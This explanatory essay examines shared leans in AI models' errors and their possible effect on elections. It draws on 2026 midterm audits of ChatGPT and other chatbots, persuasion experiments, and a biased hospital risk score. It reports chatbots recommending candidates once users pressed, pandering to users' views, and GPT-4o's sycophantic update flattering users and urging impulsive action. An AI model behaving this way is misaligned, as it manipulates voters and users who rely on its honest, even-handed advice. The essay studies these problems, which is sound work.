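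Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards, and Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers. To allow for tempting options, they estimated the difficulty of each answer choice separately, which removed much of the excess agreement. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models are unrelated or all so alike that their shared errors look like difficulty. On Hugging Face, some shared structure remained. The models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect developer and model family rather than the subjects they were good at.

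Such results depend on the models, the questions and the baseline, so Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a varied set of models, deciding in advance what kinds of agreement to treat as normal, and repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines.

If every model gives the same tempting wrong answer, however, someone seeking advice can't avoid it by switching to another company's model. In the formula b + eᵢ, errors that come from the question itself belong to the shared part, b, so a measurement adjusted for difficulty leaves out some of the error that adds up across users. The adjustment matters more when comparing models with people, who may choose the same wrong answers.

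### An attempt to rule out difficulty

Three of the leading models of mid-2026 had strongly correlated errors, even after an adjustment for difficulty. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs with a reference verdict. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues then measured each pair's difficulty by how badly a set of smaller models did on it. Across six leading models, including three versions of Gemini, adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation almost unchanged (0.465 before and 0.467 after). On a second set of questions, about safety, the average fell only from 0.42 to 0.38.

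This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the smaller models' errors were barely correlated with the leading models' errors (0.07 on the first set of questions). A pair that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, so the adjustment could not have removed much of the correlation. Mistakes in the reference verdicts would also inflate the correlation. If 4% of the verdicts were wrong and the models were right about those pairs, that alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models with measured error rates of 8%.

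The figure of 0.07 also shows that models can differ. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so a user who switches to one gets many more errors as well as different ones. A vote of all eleven models was slightly less accurate than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%).

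Leading models do not all make the same errors, either. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best combination of models to forecast questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its errors were the least correlated with those of the other models.

### Errors that move together and errors that point one way

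Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't lean in one direction overall. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each model's average error, so a lean that is the same on every question doesn't affect the result. Suppose two models both overestimate the chance of technological breakthroughs by 10 points and underestimate the chance of wars by 10 points. If they forecast equal numbers of each, their errors correlate perfectly but average zero. Two other models might both be 10 points too high on average, with otherwise unrelated errors. Their errors would have zero correlation, but the average of their forecasts would still be 10 points too high overall.

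The errors of the three models Spiro tested were correlated, and all three models leaned towards "yes", GPT-4o by 11.8 points, Claude by 7.1 and Gemini by 14.0. Averaging their forecasts leaves a lean of 11 points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 small models making rough estimates of quantities. If the models' biases had been unrelated, combining all 15 would have reduced the typical bias to about a quarter of its size, but in three of four analyses it hardly shrank.

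If all the models err in the same direction on a single referendum, their users receive a shared lean, and the result is the same whether or not those models would err the other way on the next one. Over many referendums, a shared error with no consistent direction would help each side about equally often, while a consistent lean would keep helping the same side.

Some of this lean may come from people. Spiro grouped the questions into five subjects and found that, before ChatGPT's launch, the models' errors across subjects had a correlation of 0.87 with the Metaculus crowd's. On technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases. If so, consulting the models would mostly replace one shared lean with a similar one, at least on those subjects. After the launch, the correlation fell to −0.28, but with only five subjects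 the change could easily be due to chance.

### The same advice in Sweden and Nigeria

A single model could still give different users different answers. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, tested whether Claude does so across countries. Pourdavood chose 55 questions on which countries disagree strongly from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, gender roles and democracy. Pourdavood put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries.

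Claude's answers were most like those of Germany (a correlation of 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, and Libya was last at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough usable answers, Claude's position was outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes such positions as ones that no human population holds, but this compares one respondent with averages, and many people in the country averaging 9.02 must have answered 10.

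Pourdavood then rewrote each question as a request for advice. The one about homosexuality became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned, and once for each of 12 countries with the sentence "I'm writing to you from [country]" added. A second copy of Claude rated the advice on the original survey scale. A human coder who checked 40 of these ratings mostly agreed with them.

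Naming a country barely changed the advice. The average effect size was 0.108, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, and no single country's effect was statistically significant. This average can understate how much the advice changed, because the survey's scales run in different directions. More traditional advice scores lower on homosexuality but higher on military rule, so the two shifts can offset each other.

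Counting the individual changes avoids that problem. The position of the advice changed in 138 of the 545 combinations of question and country, or 25%. It moved towards the country's average in 83 cases and away from it in 55. Some of these changes are probably random, since Claude's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The net movement towards local values was 28 cases, or about 5% of all combinations.

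Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5% of answers. In 61% it set out several views but leaned towards one, and in 30% it gave a clear recommendation. It was more willing to favour one view when giving advice than to state an opinion. When Pourdavood asked it the survey questions without telling it to pick the option that best represented its view, it refused 44% of the time.

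Whether this uniformity is a fault depends on what one thinks a neutral adviser would say to that parent. Pourdavood notes that a universalist would want the same principles to apply everywhere, while a pluralist would want advice that fits the user's circumstances. The study shows that the answers are much the same for everyone, which is relevant to r in the formula, but not how far they are from neutral. It also can't show the effect of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. A smaller and slightly newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same survey answers, but Pourdavood did not test its advice.

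### Evidence that models do adapt

An earlier study of GPT models, cited by Pourdavood, found much more adaptation. Telling the model to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's for 71% to 81% of countries. However, answering as a person from Egypt is a different task from advising one.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) contradicts Pourdavood's result more directly. It measured how far answers from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 favoured the individual over the group. When users stated their country, all three models' answers shifted towards the group, with effect sizes of 0.55 for Claude, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 1.21 for Gemini. Claude's shift was the smallest, but it was still about five times Pourdavood's average. The two studies used different questions and measures, which may explain part of the gap. Claude may also adapt more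 readily on this one dimension than across all 55 survey questions.

The language of the request also mattered, but its effect differed by model. With the country already stated, writing in the local language instead of English moved Claude's advice further towards the group and Gemini's towards the individual, and made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's. In this case, users who switched to another company's model would get advice with a different slant.

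If a model adapts its answers to the user's country, its one worldwide lean becomes many national ones. This helps if the worry is that the whole world will come to think alike. It does little for a national referendum, because nearly all the voters live in the same country and would get the same adjustment. Leans can offset each other within a country only if the model responds to something that differs between voters there, such as their politics.

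Even if a model adapts its answers to each user, its default lean still affects the overall vote unless the adaptation replaces that lean. Suppose a model advises a million voters. It shifts half of them 20 points towards A and the other half 20 points towards B, according to what each seems to want, and it also shifts everyone half a point towards A. The personal shifts cancel, but the half-point lean moves 5,000 votes towards A.

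## Chatbots as voting advisers in the 2026 US midterm elections

The referendum example assumed that every voter asks the same model, that the model leans one way, and that voters act on its advice. During the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, researchers checked the first two assumptions against real conditions. They surveyed voters, watched people chat about candidates and recorded what ChatGPT told users in their own accounts. None of them measured whether anyone voted differently as a result, so the evidence on the third assumption comes from experiments around earlier elections.

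### How many voters asked

About 8% of American adults were using AI chatbots to find information about the elections in mid-October, according to a survey of 5,273 people in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Most of these users wanted facts, such as where the candidates stood (76%) or whether something they had heard was true (71%). Two in five, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for the elections (11%) than older adults (4%).

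Other surveys give much higher figures. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites one by the nonpartisan National Conference on Citizenship, in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Someone who reads the AI-written summary above a list of search results has used an AI tool, but may not think of it as asking a chatbot. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites a survey in which about 65% of Americans said they see such summaries at least sometimes.

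Chatbots may influence minor races more than these averages suggest. Several voters interviewed for NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* relied on them for contests that get little news coverage. Adam Johnson of West Virginia, who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, still had the county commission races to look into. A voter who knows nothing else about the candidates for county commissioner has little to weigh against a slanted answer, and far fewer votes can change the result of such a race.

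### Getting a chatbot to name a candidate

In October, researchers at Yale University had about 2,500 people discuss the elections with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. The participants came from 35 states with Senate races and already used chatbots at least once a week. Most asked for basic information such as who was running, but 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, according to *دراسة أميركية*, a report on the study in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That share can't be generalized to all voters, most of whom use chatbots less often.

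When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations. After users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between. The Yale researchers did not measure whether these recommendations favoured one party or changed anyone's vote.

For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, journalists posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the journalists said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates that matched the stated politics of the liberal and conservative voters.

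Recommendations of this kind mostly cancel out overall, because a liberal and a conservative get opposite lists. A shared lean could still enter through the matching, because many voters have mixed views. Someone might oppose gun regulation and also worry about the cost of childcare. To suggest a candidate, a model has to weigh these concerns and decide whether a candidate's vague promise counts. If it tends to settle such cases in one party's favour, it pushes many undecided voters the same way, and each of them sees a recommendation that seems to follow from what they said.

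### An audit inside real accounts

Most tests of political slant send questions to a model through a programming interface, which leaves out much of what shapes answers in the consumer product, such as ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy therefore recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between 31 October and 3 November, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account.

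The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. A typical request for advice stated one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice, so the repeats let the researchers check whether memory changed its answers more than they vary under the same setting.

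In Princeton's tests before the election, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The study designs may explain why this is so far below Yale's 79%. Each Princeton question stood alone and gave one priority, while Yale's participants could describe their politics at length and keep asking. The safeguard against recommending candidates seems to have worked on the first question and weakened as the conversation went on.

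The researchers repeated the audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 users in the same states. They put the questions into the past tense where that made sense, so participants asked whom they should have voted for. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, according to CITP Blog. Most of the 34 favoured Democrats. The 34 were split evenly between answers given with memory on and with memory off, so personalisation doesn't explain them.

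A Democratic majority among these recommendations does not prove a lean. The questions raised specific concerns, such as childcare costs and corporate corruption, and the Democrat may have been the closer match on several of them. A test for a lean would need an equally long list of concerns on which Republicans are the closer match, and an agreed way of deciding who matches best.

It is also unclear why ChatGPT's answers changed between the two waves. ChatGPT may have responded to the election being over or just to the past tense. OpenAI had arranged for it to draw on Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials. ChatGPT cited that source in 78% of its voting-advice answers before the election and in none a week later. The average length of its advice also fell from 506 words to 377. The study does not establish that losing the source caused the extra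 recommendations. Whatever the cause, the change affected users of all political views without their asking for it.

### The part everyone gets and the part that is personal

Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). One can split the rating of an answer into three parts:

slant = b + pᵤ + e

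Here b is the slant common to all users, pᵤ is the adjustment that memory makes for user u, and e is the random variation between attempts. The random part averages out over many answers, and the personal part cancels to the extent that users on the two sides receive opposite adjustments.

On the news questions that the researchers asked in both waves, the average slant was −0.93 points before the election and −0.92 after it. These figures are the best available estimates of b for those questions, and they barely differ between the two groups of users.

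The tilt towards each user's own party was much smaller than the shared lean. Before the election, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Ratings shifted by a point or more towards the user's party in 19% of comparisons and by a point or more away from it in 14%. In the second wave, the shift towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

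Most of this pull should cancel out across the electorate. Democrats' answers moved 0.11 standard deviations towards the Democrats, and Republicans' answers moved 0.08 towards the Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the net movement is 0.015 standard deviations towards the Democrats, or about a hundredth of a point. The Republican figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but even if it were zero, the net movement would be only about a twentieth of a point, compared with 0.93 points for the part that everyone received.

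Personalisation may cause other problems. It gives the two parties' voters slightly different accounts of the same events, and a Democrat who hears a little more in favour of Democrats may become surer of a choice already made. The effect can be much larger in longer conversations. In *AI Pandering*, AI-played characters with different politics talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That is bad for anyone who wants to be corrected, but the pushes largely offset each other in the vote total.

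### Is 0.93 a lean?

A neutral adviser might not score zero on these questions. Some of the audit's questions were about a Republican administration, such as how its tariffs had affected the country. If most economists think a policy has raised prices, an accurate answer will include that, and a judge may rate it as favouring the opposition. A rally report that corrects a speaker's false claims will also score against the speaker's party. The average score might move the other way under a Democratic president, which would show that part of it came from the questions.

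The judges could also be biased. If both saw every answer as half a point more Democratic than it is, the true average on the news questions would be −0.43 instead of −0.93. The estimate of the personal part would not change, because the judges rated each user's answers with memory on and off together, in random order and without knowing which was which, and a constant error cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. The audit is therefore stronger evidence about personalisation, which it was built to measure, than about the lean that all users share.

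The judges came from two companies, but the second judge's agreement adds little because leading models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found for slightly older models. One judge, GPT-6.1, also came from the company whose product, ChatGPT, was being tested. If GPT-6.1 shares ChatGPT's lean, it will tend to rate ChatGPT's slanted answers as neutral, and the true figure could be larger than 0.93.

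One way to check a judge for tilt is to swap the parties in an answer and have the judge rate it again. An unbiased judge should give the two versions equal and opposite scores. If a judge gives the original −0.9 and the swapped version +0.3, its tilt is −0.3 (the average of the two), and the answer's own slant is −0.6. This works for a paragraph about two invented candidates but badly for real news, because swapping the parties in a report on the tariffs would make it false. Raters from both parties would help there, although people disagree about slant too.

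The researchers used one measure that needs no judge, which is the candidate an answer names first. With memory off, ChatGPT named the Republican first in 56% of answers to Democrats and 59% of answers to Republicans. By this measure, the lean everyone received was slightly Republican, the opposite of what the judges reported for the news questions. Incumbency or alphabetical order might explain why Republicans were named first more often. With memory on, the figure for Democrats fell to 48%, which fits a pull towards the user's party. The figure for Republicans also fell, to 56%, which doesn't fit such a pull, but that change was too small to distinguish from chance.

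The websites ChatGPT cited leaned no further left or right with memory on, and a program that measures sentiment found its answers as positive about each candidate as they were with memory off. The researchers conclude that personalisation changes what an answer emphasises. Users can hardly notice this because they normally see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with.

### Persuasion on purpose

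In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved nearly 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Likely Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump model moved about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved around 10 points towards that candidate.

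In a study published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than how developers had trained and instructed the model. About two-fifths of the initial persuasive effect remained a month later.

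In both experiments, the researchers instructed commercially available chatbots to lead people towards a given candidate or position, The Spokesman-Review reports. A voter who asks ChatGPT about tariffs gets an answer from a model with the opposite instructions. The results show what a company or a government could do if it chose to, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn of a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". But they are weak evidence of how far an ordinary answer with a slight slant moves its reader.

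### Persuasion by accident

Potter and colleagues came closer to the question in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). They first had 18 language models vote in a simulated US presidential election, and the models preferred the Democratic nominee. Then 935 registered voters each had a five-exchange conversation about the candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody instructed these models to favour either side. The Democrat's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 points before the conversations to 4.6 points afterwards.

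If the change came from people switching between the two candidates, a shift of 3.9 points in the margin means that about 1 in 50 switched, on balance. This is the most relevant estimate of what an unintended lean can do, and it's large, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to 2026. Participants had a political conversation because a study asked them to and stated their choice right afterward, whereas real voters have days or weeks to hear other things. The models are several generations old, and companies have since put more work into political balance. Part of the shift may also have come from accurate information that was new to participants and that a neutral adviser would also have given them.

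### Five million voters

If Pew's 8% applies to a state where 5 million people vote, 400,000 voters there use a chatbot for election information. If 1 in 100 of them switches from candidate B to candidate A because of the chatbot's lean, 4,000 votes move and the margin changes by 8,000, or 0.16 percentage points. If 1 in 25 switches, the margin changes by 32,000 votes, or 0.64 points.

Both switching rates are assumptions, one set below and one above the 1 in 50 that Potter and colleagues' result implies. Reach matters just as much and is also uncertain, so the table repeats the calculation for the 3.2% of adults who wanted suggestions on how to vote and for the two in five who reported any use of AI tools.

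| Share of voters reached | Voters reached | Change in margin if 1 in 100 switches | Change in margin if 1 in 25 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 160,000 | 3,200 votes (0.06 points) | 12,800 votes (0.26 points) |
| 8% | 400,000 | 8,000 votes (0.16 points) | 32,000 votes (0.64 points) |
| 40% | 2,000,000 | 40,000 votes (0.80 points) | 160,000 votes (3.20 points) |

The last row is the least realistic, because a high reach probably goes with a low switching rate. Someone who glances at a summary above the search results is much less likely to change sides than someone who talks through the ballot for an hour.

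Only a few statewide elections are close enough for the effect in the middle row to change the result. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of almost exactly 5 million, a margin of 0.24 points. Changing the margin by 8,000 votes would not have reversed that result, but changing it by 32,000 could have. The break-even rate is about 1 in 68 of the 400,000. In Florida's 2018 Senate race, Rick Scott won by 10,033 votes out of about 8.2 million, or 0.12 points. If chatbots had reached the same share of voters there, 1 in 130 of those reached would have been enough. In either case the lean would have had to favour the loser.

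A shared lean also affects every close race at once. Suppose control of the Senate depends on five states, each otherwise decided by less than 0.16 points. Local influences, such as a newspaper's endorsement or a popular pastor, will help one party in some of these states and the other party elsewhere. A chatbot that leans the same way in all five could swing all five seats to one party. Five races that close in one year would be extraordinary, but even with two, the chatbot's errors would not offset each other as local advisers' errors would.

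### Wrong dates

Some chatbot errors in 2026 had no political content. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put voters' questions to seven AI products in October. On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. NPR's journalists saw Claude tell a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they really were. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used the programming interface for part of their work. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the web version and found similar results.

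A wrong date can hurt one party more than the other without anyone intending it, because it takes more votes from the party whose supporters ask more often. Chatbot users are younger than average, and younger Americans have tended to favour Democrats. In the state with 5 million voters, Pew's figures imply that about 160,000 people ask chatbots how to register or vote. If each gets one answer, 5.9% of them, or about 9,400, receive one that could mislead. If a tenth of those people then failed to vote, and they would have split 60 to 40 between the parties, about 940 people would lose their vote. That is a serious harm to them, but it would change the margin by fewer than 200 votes.

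### Rival chatbots and wary users

So far, every chatbot in the calculation has leaned the same way. The next table changes the chatbots' behavior but keeps the 400,000 users and the switching rate of 1 in 100.

| What the 400,000 users consult | Net votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| All ask chatbots that lean towards A | 4,000 | 0.16 points |
| 60% ask one that leans towards A, 40% a balanced one | 2,400 | 0.10 points |
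| 60% ask one that leans towards A, 40% one that leans towards B | 800 | 0.03 points |
| Half ask one that leans towards A, half one that leans towards B | 0 | 0 |
| All ask chatbots that lean towards A, but half the likely switchers discount the advice | 2,000 | 0.08 points |

A balanced rival model only dilutes the lean, while one with the opposite lean removes most of it. The market in 2026 probably looked more like the second row than the third. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test of political questions in which OpenAI's model gave one-sided left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's gave both sides' arguments in more than 90% of its answers. These were short answers to set questions, so the figures don't carry over directly to a conversation about a Senate race. Some products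 aim to lean the other way, and Musk has openly tried to make Grok reflect his own views. But all 18 models that Potter and colleagues tested, from several companies, preferred the Democrat.

*AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared what the main AI companies had promised before the midterms. Anthropic said it aimed for political even-handedness, Google for neutral answers that offer a range of perspectives, and OpenAI for factual accuracy without political bias. The paper did not test whether the products kept to these promises. If all the companies succeed, the lean b falls towards zero for everyone. If they all share a mistaken idea of neutrality, their policies will make the products more alike without removing the lean.

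Two chatbots with equal and opposite leans may not reach the same kind of voter. If conservatives choose a conservative chatbot and liberals a liberal one, neither chatbot has many users to convert. Undecided voters matter most, and they may use whichever chatbot came with their phone. The chatbot with the largest share of undecided voters could then shift the election result, even if one with the opposite lean had just as many users overall.

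Rival products can also pick up the same error from the same web pages. In late October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, found Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeating an unfounded allegation against a Senate candidate in Texas. The allegation came from a clip that showed signs of a Russian operation. Someone who checked one of these tools against another at that point would have found that they agreed. When AFP tested the tools again after fact-checkers had debunked the claim, they cited the fact-checks.

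In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in April, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterms, and 38% were completely uncomfortable. This helps explain why so few people asked chatbots for voting advice. It is a weaker reason to think that those who did ask would discount the answers, because people who distrust chatbots mostly don't consult them. Users also can't discount advice they don't recognise as advice. Someone who ignores a recommendation to vote for the Democrat may still absorb an account of the tariffs that dwells on one side's arguments.

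### One answer in ten thousand

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any signs of political bias. The company had a language model grade answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and stating political opinions as the model's own, and applied this method to a sample of real traffic.

The 0.01% figure is so low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic examined 250,000 Claude conversations from October 2026 and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar and all its biased answers were about elections, 0.01% of all answers would be about 2% of election answers. This estimate combines data from two companies and treats conversations as answers, so it shows only how much the choice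 of denominator matters. For a voter, the relevant figure is the share of political answers that are biased.

Multiplying the small percentage by a huge volume would be just as misleading. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, 0.01% of them is 100,000, but that many biased answers would not change an election if half leaned each way, if their readers lived abroad, or if the readers had already made up their minds. Estimating the effect on votes requires the direction of the bias, the number of undecided voters who read the answers, and the share who switch because of them. OpenAI's estimate includes none of these.

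The estimate could also be correct and still miss the lean that matters most, a small one shared across answers. A grader that looks for visible faults in one answer at a time will pass an answer whose emphasis is slightly off. If every political answer leaned the same small amount in the same direction, the grader might pass them all, and the measured share of biased answers would be close to zero. The Princeton judges, who used a finer scale, rated only 30% of ChatGPT's answers as roughly neutral before the election. To detect a small shared lean, an auditor has to average the slant over thousands of political answers, counting left and right as opposite signs, and check whether the judges are biased themselves.

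## One change that reaches every user: a health-risk score, GPT-4o and Grok

When an auditor finds a lean in a model that everyone uses, the company behind it can remove the lean for all its users with one change, but it can also introduce a new one the same way. Neither is possible with a million human advisers, because somebody would have to persuade each one separately. American hospitals had an example of both effects before ChatGPT existed.

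### A score that predicted cost instead of need

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to identify the patients likely to need the most help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the country each year. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, give a figure of 70 million a year for this product.

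The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what the patient would cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th percentile.

Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, so cost is a skewed stand-in for need even though sicker patients usually cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including poor transport, jobs and childcare that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. Because of this gap, an accurate forecast of cost ranks a Black patient below an equally sick white patient. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic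 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Checking the algorithm's scores against the costs it was built to predict would have revealed almost no lean. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the forecasts were about equally good for both. The lean appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

Doctors could correct the lean but removed very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

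### What a different target did

The researchers then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm rated as highest risk.

| What the algorithm predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
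| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the score somewhat worse at forecasting spending, which matters to an insurer but not to a patient who needs a nurse.

The study is better known for a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, in a separate simulation. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This required data on how ill everyone had turned out to be, which no algorithm has in advance. The simulation therefore measures how large the bias was. The table shows how much of it a new target could remove.

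The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients with equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the software unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change was a trial, and the paper describes adding it to the product as a future goal.

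Giving the old algorithm more data might have made things worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when a model is trained to predict a stand-in for the real outcome, extra information can improve its predictions of the stand-in but worsen its predictions of the outcome itself. Arrests, for example, are the usual stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but police patrol one person's neighbourhood much more heavily. The person in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model helps it predict arrests but can make it worse at predicting crime.

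### What happened after 2019

Within days of the study's publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm. They told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that the company defended its product.

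Correcting Impact Pro would not have corrected competing algorithms. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged all of them by how well they predicted cost. The whole industry had the same idea of what to predict, so a hospital that changed vendors would probably have got another algorithm with the same lean. After working with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported biased algorithms throughout the health system in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*.

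In 2024 the US health department prohibited discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Health organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, and had until 1 May 2025 to comply. But the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that the department had since reorganised and taken down some of its guidance, which left its enforcement plans unclear.

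### Mullainathan's case for fixing algorithms

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, had earlier helped run a hiring experiment, published in 2004, in which fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the two projects. To find the bias of hiring managers, he and his co-author spent months collecting job advertisements, faxing invented résumés and waiting for employers to leave voicemail. The result was only an average, which did not show that any one firm was at fault. Finding the algorithm's bias was a statistical exercise, equivalent to asking it about hundreds of thousands of patients in turn.

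The algorithm's bias also appears easier to remove than the human one. Training people to recognise their implicit biases seems to have a modest effect at best. The researchers soon had a working prototype of the algorithm without the bias, and many health systems accepted their offer of free help to build their own.

In the formula for an adviser's error, b + eᵢ, the algorithm's racial bias was entirely in b, the shared part, and it came from one choice of what to predict. Racial bias in hiring is also largely shared, but it comes from the habits of thousands of separate recruiters, so no single change can remove it.

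Mullainathan's argument depends on access. His team had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with data on the patients' later health. His team wrote in the 2019 paper that such access is rare because companies usually keep these algorithms to themselves. The manufacturer also cooperated, and he concluded that it had never intended to produce biased results. Still, the bias went unreported for years. The hospital records begin in 2013, and the study appeared in October 2019.

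He accepts much of this. He is optimistic only on the condition of "proper regulation", which he says the United States does not have. Companies would have to keep the data they used to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), which Mullainathan co-wrote, similarly argues that people who build an algorithm must specify things that a human decision leaves vague, so outsiders can test more of it. The paper adds that without changes to the law, algorithms can also increase discrimination.

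### Five days of flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, but withdrew the change far faster. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

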